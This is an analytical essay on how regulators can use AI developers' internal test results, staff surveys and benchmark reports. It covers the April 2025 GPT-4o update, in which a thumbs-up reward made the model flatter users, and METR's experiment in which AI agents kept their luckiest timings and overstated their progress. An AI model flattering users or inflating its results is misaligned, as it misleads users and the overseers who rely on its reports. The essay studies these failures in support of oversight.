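Bommasani and colleagues argue that the leading AI developers know more than anyone else about their models' abilities and risks, so policymakers need access to that knowledge and an independent way to check it. They call this approach "trust but verify". They draw the lesson from tobacco and oil companies, but don't claim that AI companies have the same motives.

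The oil companies' evidence was also better. It came from long research programmes and agreed with independent academic projections, whereas an AI developer's quick test of one checkpoint may have no independent results to support it. The oil companies' history is a good reason to demand access to AI developers' internal results, but a weaker reason to believe each one.

Hindsight makes the precedents look clearer than they were, and people remember the warnings that proved right. David Gee's chapter for the European Environment Agency, *More or less precaution?*, draws on a wider set of 34 case studies, mostly of early warnings and late action. The agency also examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms, and Gee still concludes that precaution reduces harm and cost.

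In three of the case studies, four to seven people with a very rare cancer or reduced sperm counts were enough to prompt quick regulation. Such small numbers can be convincing when the condition is rare. If doctors expect 0.1 cases of a cancer in a group, the probability of four or more appearing by chance is about 4 in a million. A small internal test can be strong evidence for the same reason, if safe models almost never produce the result.

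### Rules that produce evidence

Casper and colleagues distinguish *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from *process* regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, and a requirement to print nutrition facts is a process rule. Poor scientific understanding of a risk can be a good reason to postpone a ban, but it is a reason to go ahead with a process rule, because the rule will produce some of the missing information.

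They list 15 objectives for process rules, and several of these could bring internal test results to light.

| Objective | What it could reveal |
|---|---|
| Registration of the most advanced models, released or not | That a model exists whose results nobody outside has seen |
| Reports on internal risk assessments | Tests for dangerous skills, and the company's reading of them |
| Independent risk assessments | Mistakes in the company's tests |
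| Full documents for authorities, redacted ones for the public | The evidence behind a claim in a system card |
| Protection and rewards for whistleblowers | Results that a required report left out |
| Incident reports | Serious failures, including those in testing if the law covers them |

These documents would include few of the fictional team's results. The team's choice between mixes A and B was neither a risk assessment nor an incident, and a regulator would have little use for it. The objectives would mostly reveal tests of dangerous behaviour, which matter more to the public.

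Developers may object that this is a burden, or that the information will lead to stricter rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that leading companies have already promised to do the most demanding parts, and that any stricter rules will follow because the evidence persuaded lawmakers.

The first reply doesn't settle how much work a government may demand. Under the principle of proportionality in EU law, a measure must be suitable and necessary, and its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (2026) points out that calls to produce more evidence leave open how much testing this principle would allow.

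### How far the two camps disagree

Casper and colleagues direct much of their criticism at *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, a 2024 article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. The article argued that risks should meet a high evidentiary standard to justify "highly committal" policy. Casper and colleagues consider its proposed milestones, such as a taxonomy of risks, too vague for anyone to know when they have been reached. They add that five of the 17 authors had industry ties that the article didn't disclose. A note later added to the article says that several authors had unlisted affiliations.

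The two camps now agree on much. Bommasani and four of those co-authors worked on the California report, which favours published information about safety practices and pre-release testing, legal protection for outside testers and whistleblowers, and a system for reporting harm. Casper and colleagues want similar measures. The California report also accepts evidence other than observed harm, such as simulations and historical comparisons, and notes that people can predict the damage from a nuclear weapon without watching one explode.

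The difference is smaller than the argument suggests, even on bans. Casper and colleagues concede that poor understanding can justify postponing a ban, though they don't think it always does.

The camps disagree more about what counts as enough evidence. Bommasani and colleagues want policymakers to focus on *marginal risk*, the danger that AI adds to what people could already do with older tools such as search engines. This prevents a government from blaming AI for information that anyone could find in a library. But Casper and colleagues think forecasts of future marginal risk will always be partly speculative, so a government that insists on knowing the marginal risk before it acts could wait indefinitely. They also trust the existing evidence less, because industry pays for much of the research and scientists tend to study what is easy to measure.

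An if-then rule could help people who disagree in this way. It states in advance which finding would trigger which response, so they need to agree on the response but not on whether the finding will ever appear.

### What evidence reaches regulators

US agencies generally have to invite public comments on a proposed rule and consider them before making it final. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, studied the evidence in such comments. They chose 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI, from ten agencies, that had led to a government response. Of 13,698 comments, they kept 2,664 after removing duplicates, attachments under two pages and files without usable text. They used software to extract the sources each comment cited, and sorted 26,540 citations into four types.

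| Type of source | Citations | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Websites, including news and company blogs | 14,403 | 54% |
| Research articles | 5,364 | 20% |
| Government resources | 5,095 | 19% |
| Legal sources | 1,678 | 6% |

In comments of equal length, universities and civil society groups cited more than twice as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations cited far more legal and government sources than businesses did. About 42 percent of the research citations were to preprints, which had not been peer reviewed when the comment was submitted. No group relied on preprints significantly more than the others.

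Tran and colleagues had expected businesses to cite their own work more often than other groups did, but found no reliable difference. Thirty-eight organisations of several kinds accounted for 55 percent of all self-citations.

These findings count against the idea that industry uses public comments to overwhelm regulators with technical material. Tran and colleagues also see a conflict between industry's calls for evidence-based policy and how little evidence businesses submit. This criticism may be unfair to AI developers, because the business category includes companies of every kind. The study leaves out lobbying and private meetings, and it can't show whether any citation changed a rule.

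It also doesn't measure how many internal test results reach regulators. Citing a score on a company's blog would count as citing a website, and a commenter who mentions an unpublished score has no source to cite. Still, if businesses mostly cite websites, regulators probably can't rely on public comments to learn what developers have found in private.

### A worked example of a graded standard

If regulators have to use rough results, they can ask for less evidence when a mistake would do less damage. *Late lessons from early warnings*, a volume on environmental hazards, argues that the right level of proof depends on the costs, who bears them and the consequences of being wrong. For AI, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) adds whether an error can be reversed and what else the regulator could do.

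Suppose an engineer on the fictional team writes a rough test of whether a model can break into the control system of a water plant. A checkpoint succeeds in a simulation that has no alarms or staff. The regulator believes that 5 percent of such models are dangerous, and that the test gives a warning for 60 percent of dangerous models and 15 percent of safe ones. These figures and the ones below are invented. After the warning, the chance that the model is dangerous is

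0.05 × 0.60 / (0.05 × 0.60 + 0.95 × 0.15) = 17 percent

A dangerous model would do $1 billion of damage if the company released it. Banning its release for six months would cost $300 million and prevent 80 percent of the damage, so at a probability of danger p, a ban is worthwhile if

p × 0.8 × $1,000 million > $300 million

This requires a probability above 37.5 percent, and the warning falls well short.

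The regulator could instead order an outside test that delays release by two weeks and costs $10 million in all. Suppose the test detects 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags 10 percent of safe ones. The chance that this model is dangerous would rise to 65 percent if the test flags it, making a ban worthwhile, and fall to about 2 percent if it doesn't. Banning only the models that the test flags would save an average of $53 million per warning, well over the cost of the test.

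But the regulator can order the test only if it hears about the warning. About one model in six would produce a warning, and acting on it would save $43 million on average after paying for the outside test. A duty to report such warnings would therefore be worth about $7.5 million per model, even before there was any evidence against a particular model. The paperwork for that duty could not reasonably cost more than this.

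| Measure | Cost | Worthwhile if the chance of danger exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Duty to report warnings | $0.5 million per model | 2.4% before the internal test |
| Two-week outside test | $10 million | 8.3% after the warning |
| Six-month ban | $300 million | 37.5% |

The internal result is too weak to support a ban, but it raises the estimated chance of danger from 5 to 17 percent, which is enough to justify the outside test. The engineers reasoned similarly when they chose mix B on a lead of eight questions, but the regulator has several decisions to make, and each needs a different amount of evidence.

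The $1 billion damage estimate is the least certain number. When the evidence leaves several credible possibilities, *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* recommends asking whether the same action would be justified under each. The outside test is the best response to the warning if the damage would be between about $650 million and $15.7 billion. The regulator should do nothing if the damage would be below that range and ban the model at once if it would be above it. People who disagree widely about the damage could therefore still agree on the outside test.

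### Overreaction and selective leaks

Critics of this approach fear that governments will impose bans without investigating first. EFF, a digital rights group, argues for example that lawmakers are using statistically flawed studies to justify laws that would keep young people off social media, which it considers a serious restriction of their rights.

Expert bodies can reach very different conclusions about the same field. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, compared three prominent US reports on social media and adolescent health. The US Surgeon General's office wanted to limit children's access, while the National Academies warned against going further than the data allowed. Fewer than 1 percent of the sources appeared in all three reports. Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski warn that policies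 built on overstated evidence can do unintended harm and reduce trust in science. The three reports used published research, and rough internal results would leave even more room to select evidence.

Leaks make selection bias worse. Suppose the team ran 20 independent tests like the one for the water plant, each with a 15 percent chance of a false warning. Even a safe model would have a 96 percent chance of producing at least one warning. If an employee leaked only one warning, the chance that the model was dangerous would still be about 5 percent, but a regulator who didn't know about the other 19 tests would put it at 17 percent.

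A reporting duty can reduce this problem if it requires developers to disclose every result from a specified set of tests and the number of tests they ran. Confidential whistleblower channels also help, because a regulator who receives one alarming result can demand the rest before the first becomes public.

Developers might respond by running fewer tests, as they might if they feared lawsuits. A law could prevent that by requiring certain tests, but then the government would have to choose them and keep them up to date. The government could also adopt if-then rules and make emergency bans expire unless an outside test confirms the warning. Politicians may still find it hard to let a ban expire after weeks of frightening headlines.

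## Whether staff impressions and surveys can count as evidence

A duty to report warnings depends on someone having recorded a result, but often the first sign of trouble is only an employee's feeling that a model is behaving oddly. Companies also base some public safety claims largely on what a few employees think. Such opinions are the least formal kind of internal iteration evidence. In one well-documented case they were right when the test scores were misleading, but people have also misjudged something as simple as how long their own work took.

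### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, *sycophantic*. The model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains in unusual detail how the company approved the update.

The update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of feedback, the model's memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal (a score that training pushes the model to raise) based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Ablations can easily miss a problem like this, because each change may show a small gain when tested separately while weakening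 a safeguard too slightly for the harm to be visible.

OpenAI then put the combined model through its usual checks.

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus answers on subjects such as suicide | Included no test for sycophancy |
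| Vibe checks (informal judgements by staff) | How the model felt in use | Some expert testers said it "felt" slightly off |
| A/B test | Clicks, preferences and usage among a small group of users | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI's published rules for its models discourage sycophancy, and staff had discussed the risk for some time. But the testers did not identify sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update that scored well because a few people felt uneasy. It launched the update and later called that decision "the wrong call".

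The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. Late that night staff changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the company gives the model. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, thinks most engineers would have been tempted to do the same. They spend their careers raising scores, and OpenAI had hundreds of signals to look at, so it would be easy to assume that these covered everything important. Lambert adds that relying on an impression feels risky, because people who look for oddities in a model can talk themselves into thinking it either good or bad.

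### Why "slightly off" was hard to use

OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. That is sensible, but the testers' original warning that the model felt "slightly off" is still vague. It doesn't identify a behaviour or how often it occurs, and no test result could prove it wrong. A regulator who had obtained the testers' comments before the launch could therefore have made little use of them as evidence.

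People remember these comments because the launch failed. OpenAI's account doesn't mention how often testers had felt uneasy about an update that turned out fine, and the value of the warning depends heavily on that. Suppose that 5 percent of updates have a serious behavioural fault, and that testers feel uneasy about 80 percent of the faulty ones. If they also feel uneasy about 30 percent of the sound ones, the chance that a doubted update is faulty is

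0.05 × 0.80 / (0.05 × 0.80 + 0.95 × 0.30) = 12 percent

If they doubt only 5 percent of the sound ones, it is 46 percent. These figures are invented, but even 12 percent may justify a delay. By the rule used to choose between data mixes, the delay is worthwhile if a bad launch would do more than about seven times as much harm as a needless delay.

First impressions of other models have been wrong. In *Why it takes months to tell if new AI models are good*, software engineer Goedecke recalls that most people were disappointed by GPT-5 when it came out. Three months later, Goedecke preferred a version of it to any other model for coding. Goedecke argues that judging a model properly means trying it on problems one is already working on, which takes far longer than a quick, informal test. Judging also becomes harder as models improve. Similarly, a weak chess player who loses to both a 1980s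 engine and a modern one can't tell from the games that the modern one is much stronger.

In *Evaluation blind spots and eliciting moving targets*, a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, Jessica suggests that experts may notice subtle changes that benchmarks miss, but that their idea of an appropriate personality for a model will probably shift as they learn what models can do. Two testers a year apart could judge the same behaviour differently. Jessica also asks how much these judgements reveal about the actual risk of an update.

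### Surveys in place of worn-out tests

Staff opinions matter even more in claims about whether AI can do AI research. Anthropic used to test this with a set of automated research tasks. If a model failed them, the company could be fairly confident that the model would not greatly speed up research. But recent models do so well that the results no longer rule out a large speedup.

In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic relied mainly on what it had seen of the model in daily work. The employee responsible for its scaling policy judged that the model was not close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. The company acknowledged that it is hard to show outsiders the basis for this judgement. It gave examples of the model's mistakes and reported a survey of 18 people.

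One of the 18 respondents thought the model could already replace an entry-level research scientist or engineer. Four gave it a 50 percent chance of being able to do so after three months of work on its *scaffolding*, the software that lets it use tools and carry out long tasks. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the questions with the respondents, as had happened with the previous model, but it did not do so this time. When METR cited the survey in July 2026, it wrote that four of the 18 thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher after those three months, which sounds more definite than the 50 percent chance they had given.

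The earlier discussions concerned a survey of 16 employees about Claude Opus 4.6. According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), five employees at first gave an answer other than "unlikely", and Anthropic contacted them to clarify what they meant. Anthropic then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly said so, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report.

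METR saw no sign of strong pressure on the five employees, although it had only summaries of the conversations. But following up on only one kind of answer biases a survey even when everyone is honest. Suppose three of 16 employees really think the model meets the threshold, and everyone has a one-in-five chance of misreading the question and giving the opposite answer. On average, five people will say yes. If the company clears up misunderstandings with only those five, the average falls to 2.4. That is closer to the true number, three, but it is too low because the company hasn't spoken to the people who said no by mistake.

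METR found other flaws in the Opus survey:

- The lowest available answer was "<50% chance", so an employee who thought the risk was 1 percent and one who thought it was 49 percent ticked the same box.
- The title referred to ASL-4, a stricter tier in Anthropic's safety policy, and the opening lines told staff that the company would use their answers to decide whether the model belonged there.
- The table with the most important question asked about abilities "that we don't expect to see" within three months.

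METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on its own tests of the model and on months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated a field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's original evidence alone. Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review, which makes the criticism more credible.

A larger survey helps less than one might expect if colleagues make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two respondents have a correlation of ρ, the average of n answers is only as accurate as that of

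n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent people. With ρ at an assumed 0.3, 18 employees are worth 3.0 independent judges and 130 employees are worth 3.3. People who share an office, use the same model for the same kind of work and hear the same stories about it could easily have errors that similar.

### What fourfold productivity means

The Mythos Preview system card also reports that technical staff felt about four times as productive with the model as with no AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives more detail about a March 2026 poll of 130 research employees. The median respondent estimated producing about four times as much output as without any AI, on the kinds of project they would have worked on anyway. The company expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

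Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a response to the system card, complains that outsiders couldn't tell what the number meant. It might mean that AI helps as much as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. It might mean that AI helps as much as having four times as many employees, which is less useful because a larger group can't always divide the work. Or it might mean that last week's tasks would have taken four times as long without AI, although staff would never have done some of them by hand.

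The choice of meaning has large consequences. Redwood Research's rough formula for the speed of AI research, where L is how much faster all employees work and C is the growth in computing power for experiments, is

research speed = L^0.55 × C^0.45

It attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to research and the other third to larger training runs. If computing power stays the same, the overall speed is then (2/3) × L^0.55 + 1/3.

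| Employees work this much faster | Overall AI progress by this formula |
|---|---|
| 1.55 times (Redwood Research's own guess) | 1.2 times as fast |
| 4 times | 1.8 times |
| 5.3 times | 2 times |
| 40 times | 5.4 times |

Anthropic's threshold for dramatic acceleration is a doubling of progress, and a real fourfold gain of this kind would come close to that threshold. But Anthropic estimated that a doubling would require a productivity gain about ten times larger than the one its staff reported. The exponents in the formula are uncertain, but a better poll alone could not settle a disagreement this large. Redwood Research asked the company to publish its reasoning or let an outsider review it.

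Other workers give lower estimates when asked about value rather than speed. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the wording of the question. One reason for the difference is that people use AI to quickly do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard. Seven people claimed a tenfold or greater gain in value on at least two questions. METR found public work by only two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

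METR explained its caution about such evidence in a July 2026 note proposing a new way to measure how well AI agents improve code. Researchers can't easily run an experiment to measure productivity gains accurately, and the published estimates, about fourfold from Anthropic and twofold from METR, both came with strong warnings. METR added that the amount of code people produce is a weak measure of research productivity, and that reports of AI contributions are biased towards successes. It considered the survey about replacing researchers useful but hard to turn into a measure of acceleration.

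The note's own experiment shows how an observer could get the wrong impression. METR asked AI agents to speed up the training of a very small language model. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 recorded steady progress, but the improvement disappeared when METR reran their final versions, because the agents had kept their luckiest timings. Similarly, in the first weeks of Mythos Preview's internal use at Anthropic, several staff members thought the model had made a major research contribution by itself. When the company looked into each claim, the contribution was real but smaller than it first seemed, or different in kind. Anthropic checked mainly the positive claims, so it would not have found contributions that staff had underrated.

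### Developers who misjudged their own speed

The best-known evidence against self-reports comes from a trial METR ran in early 2025. Sixteen experienced developers worked on open-source projects they knew well. METR randomly allowed AI tools on some of their 246 tasks and forbade them on the others, so that a difference in average time would reflect the tools and not the difficulty of the tasks.

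The developers expected AI to shorten their work by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed it had shortened it by 20 percent. The tasks actually took 19 percent longer with AI. Their estimate of AI's effect on work they had just done themselves was off by about 40 percentage points.

The slowdown result is now out of date because it was measured with tools from early 2025, and even then people working on unfamiliar code might have worked faster with AI. METR started a second trial later that year and announced new data in February 2026 (METR 2026). Developers who had been in the first trial took about 18 percent less time with AI, and new recruits about 4 percent less, though neither result was clearly different from zero. METR considered the estimates unreliable because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part and others held back the tasks for which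 they most wanted AI, which probably made it look less helpful than it was.

METR knows that developers were once badly wrong about their speed, but not how wrong they are today, so subtracting 40 points from a current survey would be a mistake. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group in its 2026 survey, possibly because knowing about the trial had made them more realistic. They may also have overcorrected, or AI may help less in their jobs.

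### Claude's rating of its own share of the work

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure that doesn't depend on asking employees how they feel. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The figure that received the most attention was the share of Anthropic's AI research and development work that Claude "leads", about 26 percent.

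The scale runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. Claude leads a task if it can do most of the work from general instructions while people only supervise. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on the method, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task and how much AI contributed, and a separate copy of Claude assigned the grade. It graded no work as fully autonomous, but more than 90 percent as collaboration or above. Claude led 26 percent of the work, up from under 1 percent in February.

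This is more systematic than a poll of 18 people, and a company can repeat it every month. But the two copies of Claude probably share blind spots, so the second is a poor check on the first. If work records describe successes more fully than the help people gave, both copies may overestimate what the AI did.

The February figure limits how large one kind of grading error could have been. Suppose the grader wrongly labels 10 percent of the tasks that people led as led by Claude, and misses 10 percent of those that Claude did lead. A reported 26 percent would then mean a true share of 20 percent. But with the same error rates in February, the grader would have reported at least 10 percent, and it reported less than 1. If Anthropic used the same procedure for both months, a constant error of that size can't explain the increase. The error could have grown, though, because by August much more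 work may have been close to the boundary between collaborating and leading, where a lenient grader makes the most mistakes.

People could check this with fairly little effort. If experienced researchers graded 100 randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's answers, and disagreed with Claude on ten, the error rate would be about 10 percent, give or take 6 points. Anthropic plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor these measurements.

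*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an outside study that considered staff opinions alongside other internal data. METR spent 11 weeks between August and October studying Anthropic's benchmark results, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, though other ways of analysing the benchmarks gave results between 1.1 and 2.9 times. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

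The surveys are more useful here because they can help explain a change that the benchmark results also show. But outsiders can't check how METR combined the evidence. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of what the team had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers.

### Making judgements checkable

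A company can improve most of this evidence without losing speed. The easiest step is to write down the questions and the rule for interpreting the answers before anyone sees the responses. METR recommends neutral wording and either a lowest option such as "<1% chance" or a free choice of percentage. The rule should also cover follow-up conversations, so that everyone gets one or nobody does. A survey about productivity should state whether "productivity" means speed or value.

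Testers can check a vague impression by comparing versions blind, without knowing which is which. Suppose one of OpenAI's testers had suspected that the new GPT-4o agreed with people too readily. Colleagues could have read pairs of answers to fresh questions, with one answer from each version in random order, and picked the more flattering answer. If they were 65 percent likely to pick the new version each time, about 85 pairs would give an 80 percent chance of a statistically significant result. Five people could read 17 pairs each in an afternoon.

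Testers also have to be asked the right question. OpenAI's A/B test let users compare versions, but it measured what they liked, and many people like flattery. Blinding also fails if testers recognise a version by its style. Staff still need the informal vibe check to get ideas for what to test.

Publishing the number of people invited to a survey shows how much those who didn't respond could change the result. Anthropic reports that 18 people responded to its Mythos Preview survey, but not how it selected them. If it had invited 60 people, the share of them who would give the same answer as those four or a stronger one could be anywhere from 7 to 77 percent. METR is more open about its own survey. It reports that only about 2 percent of the people it emailed replied and that it paid roughly 70 percent of participants, and it warns that the sample may well be biased.

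Researchers disagree about whom to ask. METR would prioritize managers and productivity specialists, who may see a team's gains more clearly than individuals do. Redwood Research cares more about reaching employees who understand the different meanings of productivity and have thought carefully about forecasting than about getting an unbiased sample. Ideally, it would have an outside body run the survey the same way at every company. These aims conflict only if a company publishes a single average. The company could report the specialists' answers and those of a random sample separately, and readers would learn something from any difference.

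The most valuable addition would be a record of how past judgements turned out. Forecasters often use the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

score = (probability − outcome)²

Lower scores are better. Someone who gives a 10 percent chance to something that doesn't happen scores 0.01, and someone who gives it 50 percent scores 0.25. Nobody can score an answer of "<50%", which is another reason to avoid it. A company could keep a similar record for vibe checks by logging every tester's objection before launch, including objections to updates that later caused no trouble. After enough launches, it would know the testers' false-alarm rate, which is missing from OpenAI's account of GPT-4o. OpenAI released only five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year,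 so a record of major updates alone might take years to build, but smaller updates and rejected candidates would add to it.

The four employees who gave Mythos Preview an even chance were assuming three months of work on its tools, and if nobody did that work, their forecast can't be checked. Survey writers can avoid this problem by asking about events that someone will observe. METR has begun to do so with the 349 workers it surveyed. Their median estimate was that AI multiplied the value of their work by 1.3 in March 2025 and by 2 in March 2026, and they expected it to reach 2.5 by March 2027. METR wants to survey the same people again and compare their forecasts with what they report then. That would test whether their answers are consistent, but somebody would also have to measure their work to find out whether the answers are right.

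## What documentation and controls would make an internal result citable

A company can make a staff survey easier to check by publishing the questions and the number of people it asked. A benchmark score needs more documentation because it depends on many settings that aren't clear from the percentage alone. Several groups have published lists of what developers should report, and a few laws now require some of it. Most of this guidance is for finished models, but much of it would also apply to a comparison made during training.

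### What published scores leave out

Even the results that developers publish are hard to compare. *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* (Baack, Buschek and Bohacek, 2026) examines the benchmarks that 11 developers highlighted when they announced 139 models in 2025. Of the 231 benchmarks, 63.2 percent appeared in only one developer's announcements and 38.5 percent for only one model. Developers also described the same benchmark as a test of different skills at different times. The study left out system cards, which often cover more tests, so the overlap between companies may be larger in those documents.

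Two scores on the same benchmark can measure different things. Anthropic tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 489 of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified and gave it a planning tool. For Claude 4, the company used all 500 tasks, removed the planning tool and turned off step-by-step reasoning. For Claude Opus 4.6, it turned reasoning back on and averaged 25 attempts, up from five for Opus 4.5. The Opus 4.6 system card listed several models' scores side by side, but only Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had gone through the same procedure. OpenAI used a subset of 477 tasks.

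Some of these changes matter more than others. An average of 25 attempts estimates the same quantity as an average of five, only more precisely. Leaving out tasks can distort the score more. A model that solves 350 of the 500 tasks scores 70 percent, but if the model fails all 23 tasks that OpenAI omits, its score rises to 73.4 percent. Turning reasoning on changes what the test measures, and no later calculation can correct for that.

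*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined about 102,000 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks. For 96.5 percent of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring rule, the record lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outsider had both reported a result, the outsiders' records contained 16.6 percent of these settings and the developers' contained none. For 98.2 percent of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the study's 5 percent threshold about half the time.

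The researchers took these results from a shared database filled by volunteers and conversion software. A setting that a developer mentions in a footnote may never reach it, so the figures probably make developers look somewhat worse than they are. But the figures agree with *EvalCards* (2025), a separate proposal with a similar name, which reports difficulty in collecting consistent test details for three popular models.

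### Five sets of reporting rules

The most exact rules cover only benchmark tests of chemical and biological skills. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) proposes them as a reporting standard, developed with advice from 23 experts. NIST's draft guidance, AI 800-2, covers automated benchmarks in general. The guidance is voluntary and mainly for technical staff, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

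*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises outside testers. The network consists of government AI institutes from ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The shorter *What information should AI evaluators share?* from Canada's industry department, ISED, offers guidance for anyone who publishes a test result. Evaluation Cards, a system built by Reuel and colleagues, gathers published results and shows readers which details are missing.

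| Rules | Main demands | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| STREAM | 28 items, from the number of questions to the result that would have changed the conclusion | Whether the test was any good |
| NIST AI 800-2 (draft) | A stated purpose, error bars and claims no broader than the test | Whether anyone has to comply |
| International network | Separate questions for tuning and for the final score, full logs, a record of discarded settings | How to build a test or interpret its result |
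| Canada's guidance | Purpose, method, exact model, uncertainty, conflicts of interest | How much detail is enough |
| Evaluation Cards | None, but missing details are visible | Why a detail is missing |

STREAM asks for the most detail about how a developer got from a score to a conclusion. It says a report should explain which results would "rule in" or "rule out" a dangerous skill, how long staff had to interpret the results before release, and whether they disagreed. When a detail is too dangerous to publish, the developer should show it to an independent body and publish that body's statement, which would let readers tell whether the omission was justified.

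The network's advice is most useful for ablations, because it asks evaluators to record the settings they tried and discarded, while the fictional team's message gave only the winning one. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST's draft recommends that evaluators consider publishing results for individual questions and, as an emerging practice, full transcripts. The Princeton researchers, who ran 14 leading models through more than 500 benchmark runs, argue that evaluators should also have to repeat every task, since one successful attempt may be luck. NIST had apparently not finished AI 800-2 by early December 2026, when the agency was inviting comments on a separate draft on measuring how much AI helps people perform a task.

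Developers have been slow to fill in forms like these, so Reuel and colleagues extract what they can automatically and accept incomplete records. The EvalEval Coalition's *Evaluation Cards for Policymakers* tells officials to treat a company's score as "a claim, not an audited fact". It also warns that the site doesn't certify any model as safe.

### How far system cards met STREAM

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) compares three reports from spring 2025 against STREAM. The reports cover OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of STREAM's 28 criteria are alternatives, such as those for human and automatic grading, so the comparison counted 23.

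For 16 of the 23 criteria, at least one report met the criterion partly or fully for at least one test, and for 8 of those 16, at least one report met it fully. No report met the other seven. These figures combine the best results from all three reports, and each report did worse on its own. For any single test, the Gemini report met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria and the Opus 4 report at most 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for one test of laboratory procedures but 8 of 22 for a set of long questions on biological risk.

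None of the reports included an example question, a full account of elicitation or a specific result that would have overturned its conclusion. The last omission matters most to a regulator, because a company that names such a result beforehand can't easily explain it away if it appears.

A small change of method can hide progress. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59 percent on a test of virology troubleshooting, using a version in which the model picks one correct answer. SecureBio, the nonprofit that created the test, recommends a harder version in which the model must pick every correct answer. When SecureBio ran that version, o3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent. A policymaker who saw only OpenAI's scores would have concluded that o3 was no better than o1 at this skill.

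All three graders helped write STREAM, and they acknowledge that other people might score some items differently, though they sent their assessments to the companies for comment. The reports came out before STREAM, so the count measures what was customary in early 2025, not whether companies ignored a rule. Reed and colleagues think reporting has become more detailed over time. They chose three of the most detailed reports then available, so other developers' reports probably fell further short of the standard.

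### What the law makes developers write down

Laws often require testing without defining it. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, note that Article 55 of the EU's AI Act calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art" but doesn't specify them. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the Act, supplies much of the detail. As the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science notes, the Code requires tests to be reproducible and valid both under test conditions and in the real world. Companies can start from METR's (2025) public-domain sample framework, which has sections on test standards and updating model reports.

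California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less detail. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a data set of legal rules, reproduces the legislature's finding that "not all developers are providing reporting that is consistent and sufficient". The law's most extensive requirements apply to developers that build very large models and have annual revenue above $500 million.

| | EU Code of Practice | California's SB 53 |
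|---|---|---|
| What the developer reports | How it ran, scored and elicited each relevant test, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs | Summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
| Who receives it | The EU's AI Office, with a summary for the public where needed | The public |
| What it may remove | From the public summary, sensitive commercial information and details that would weaken safeguards | Trade secrets and details that affect cybersecurity, public safety or national security |
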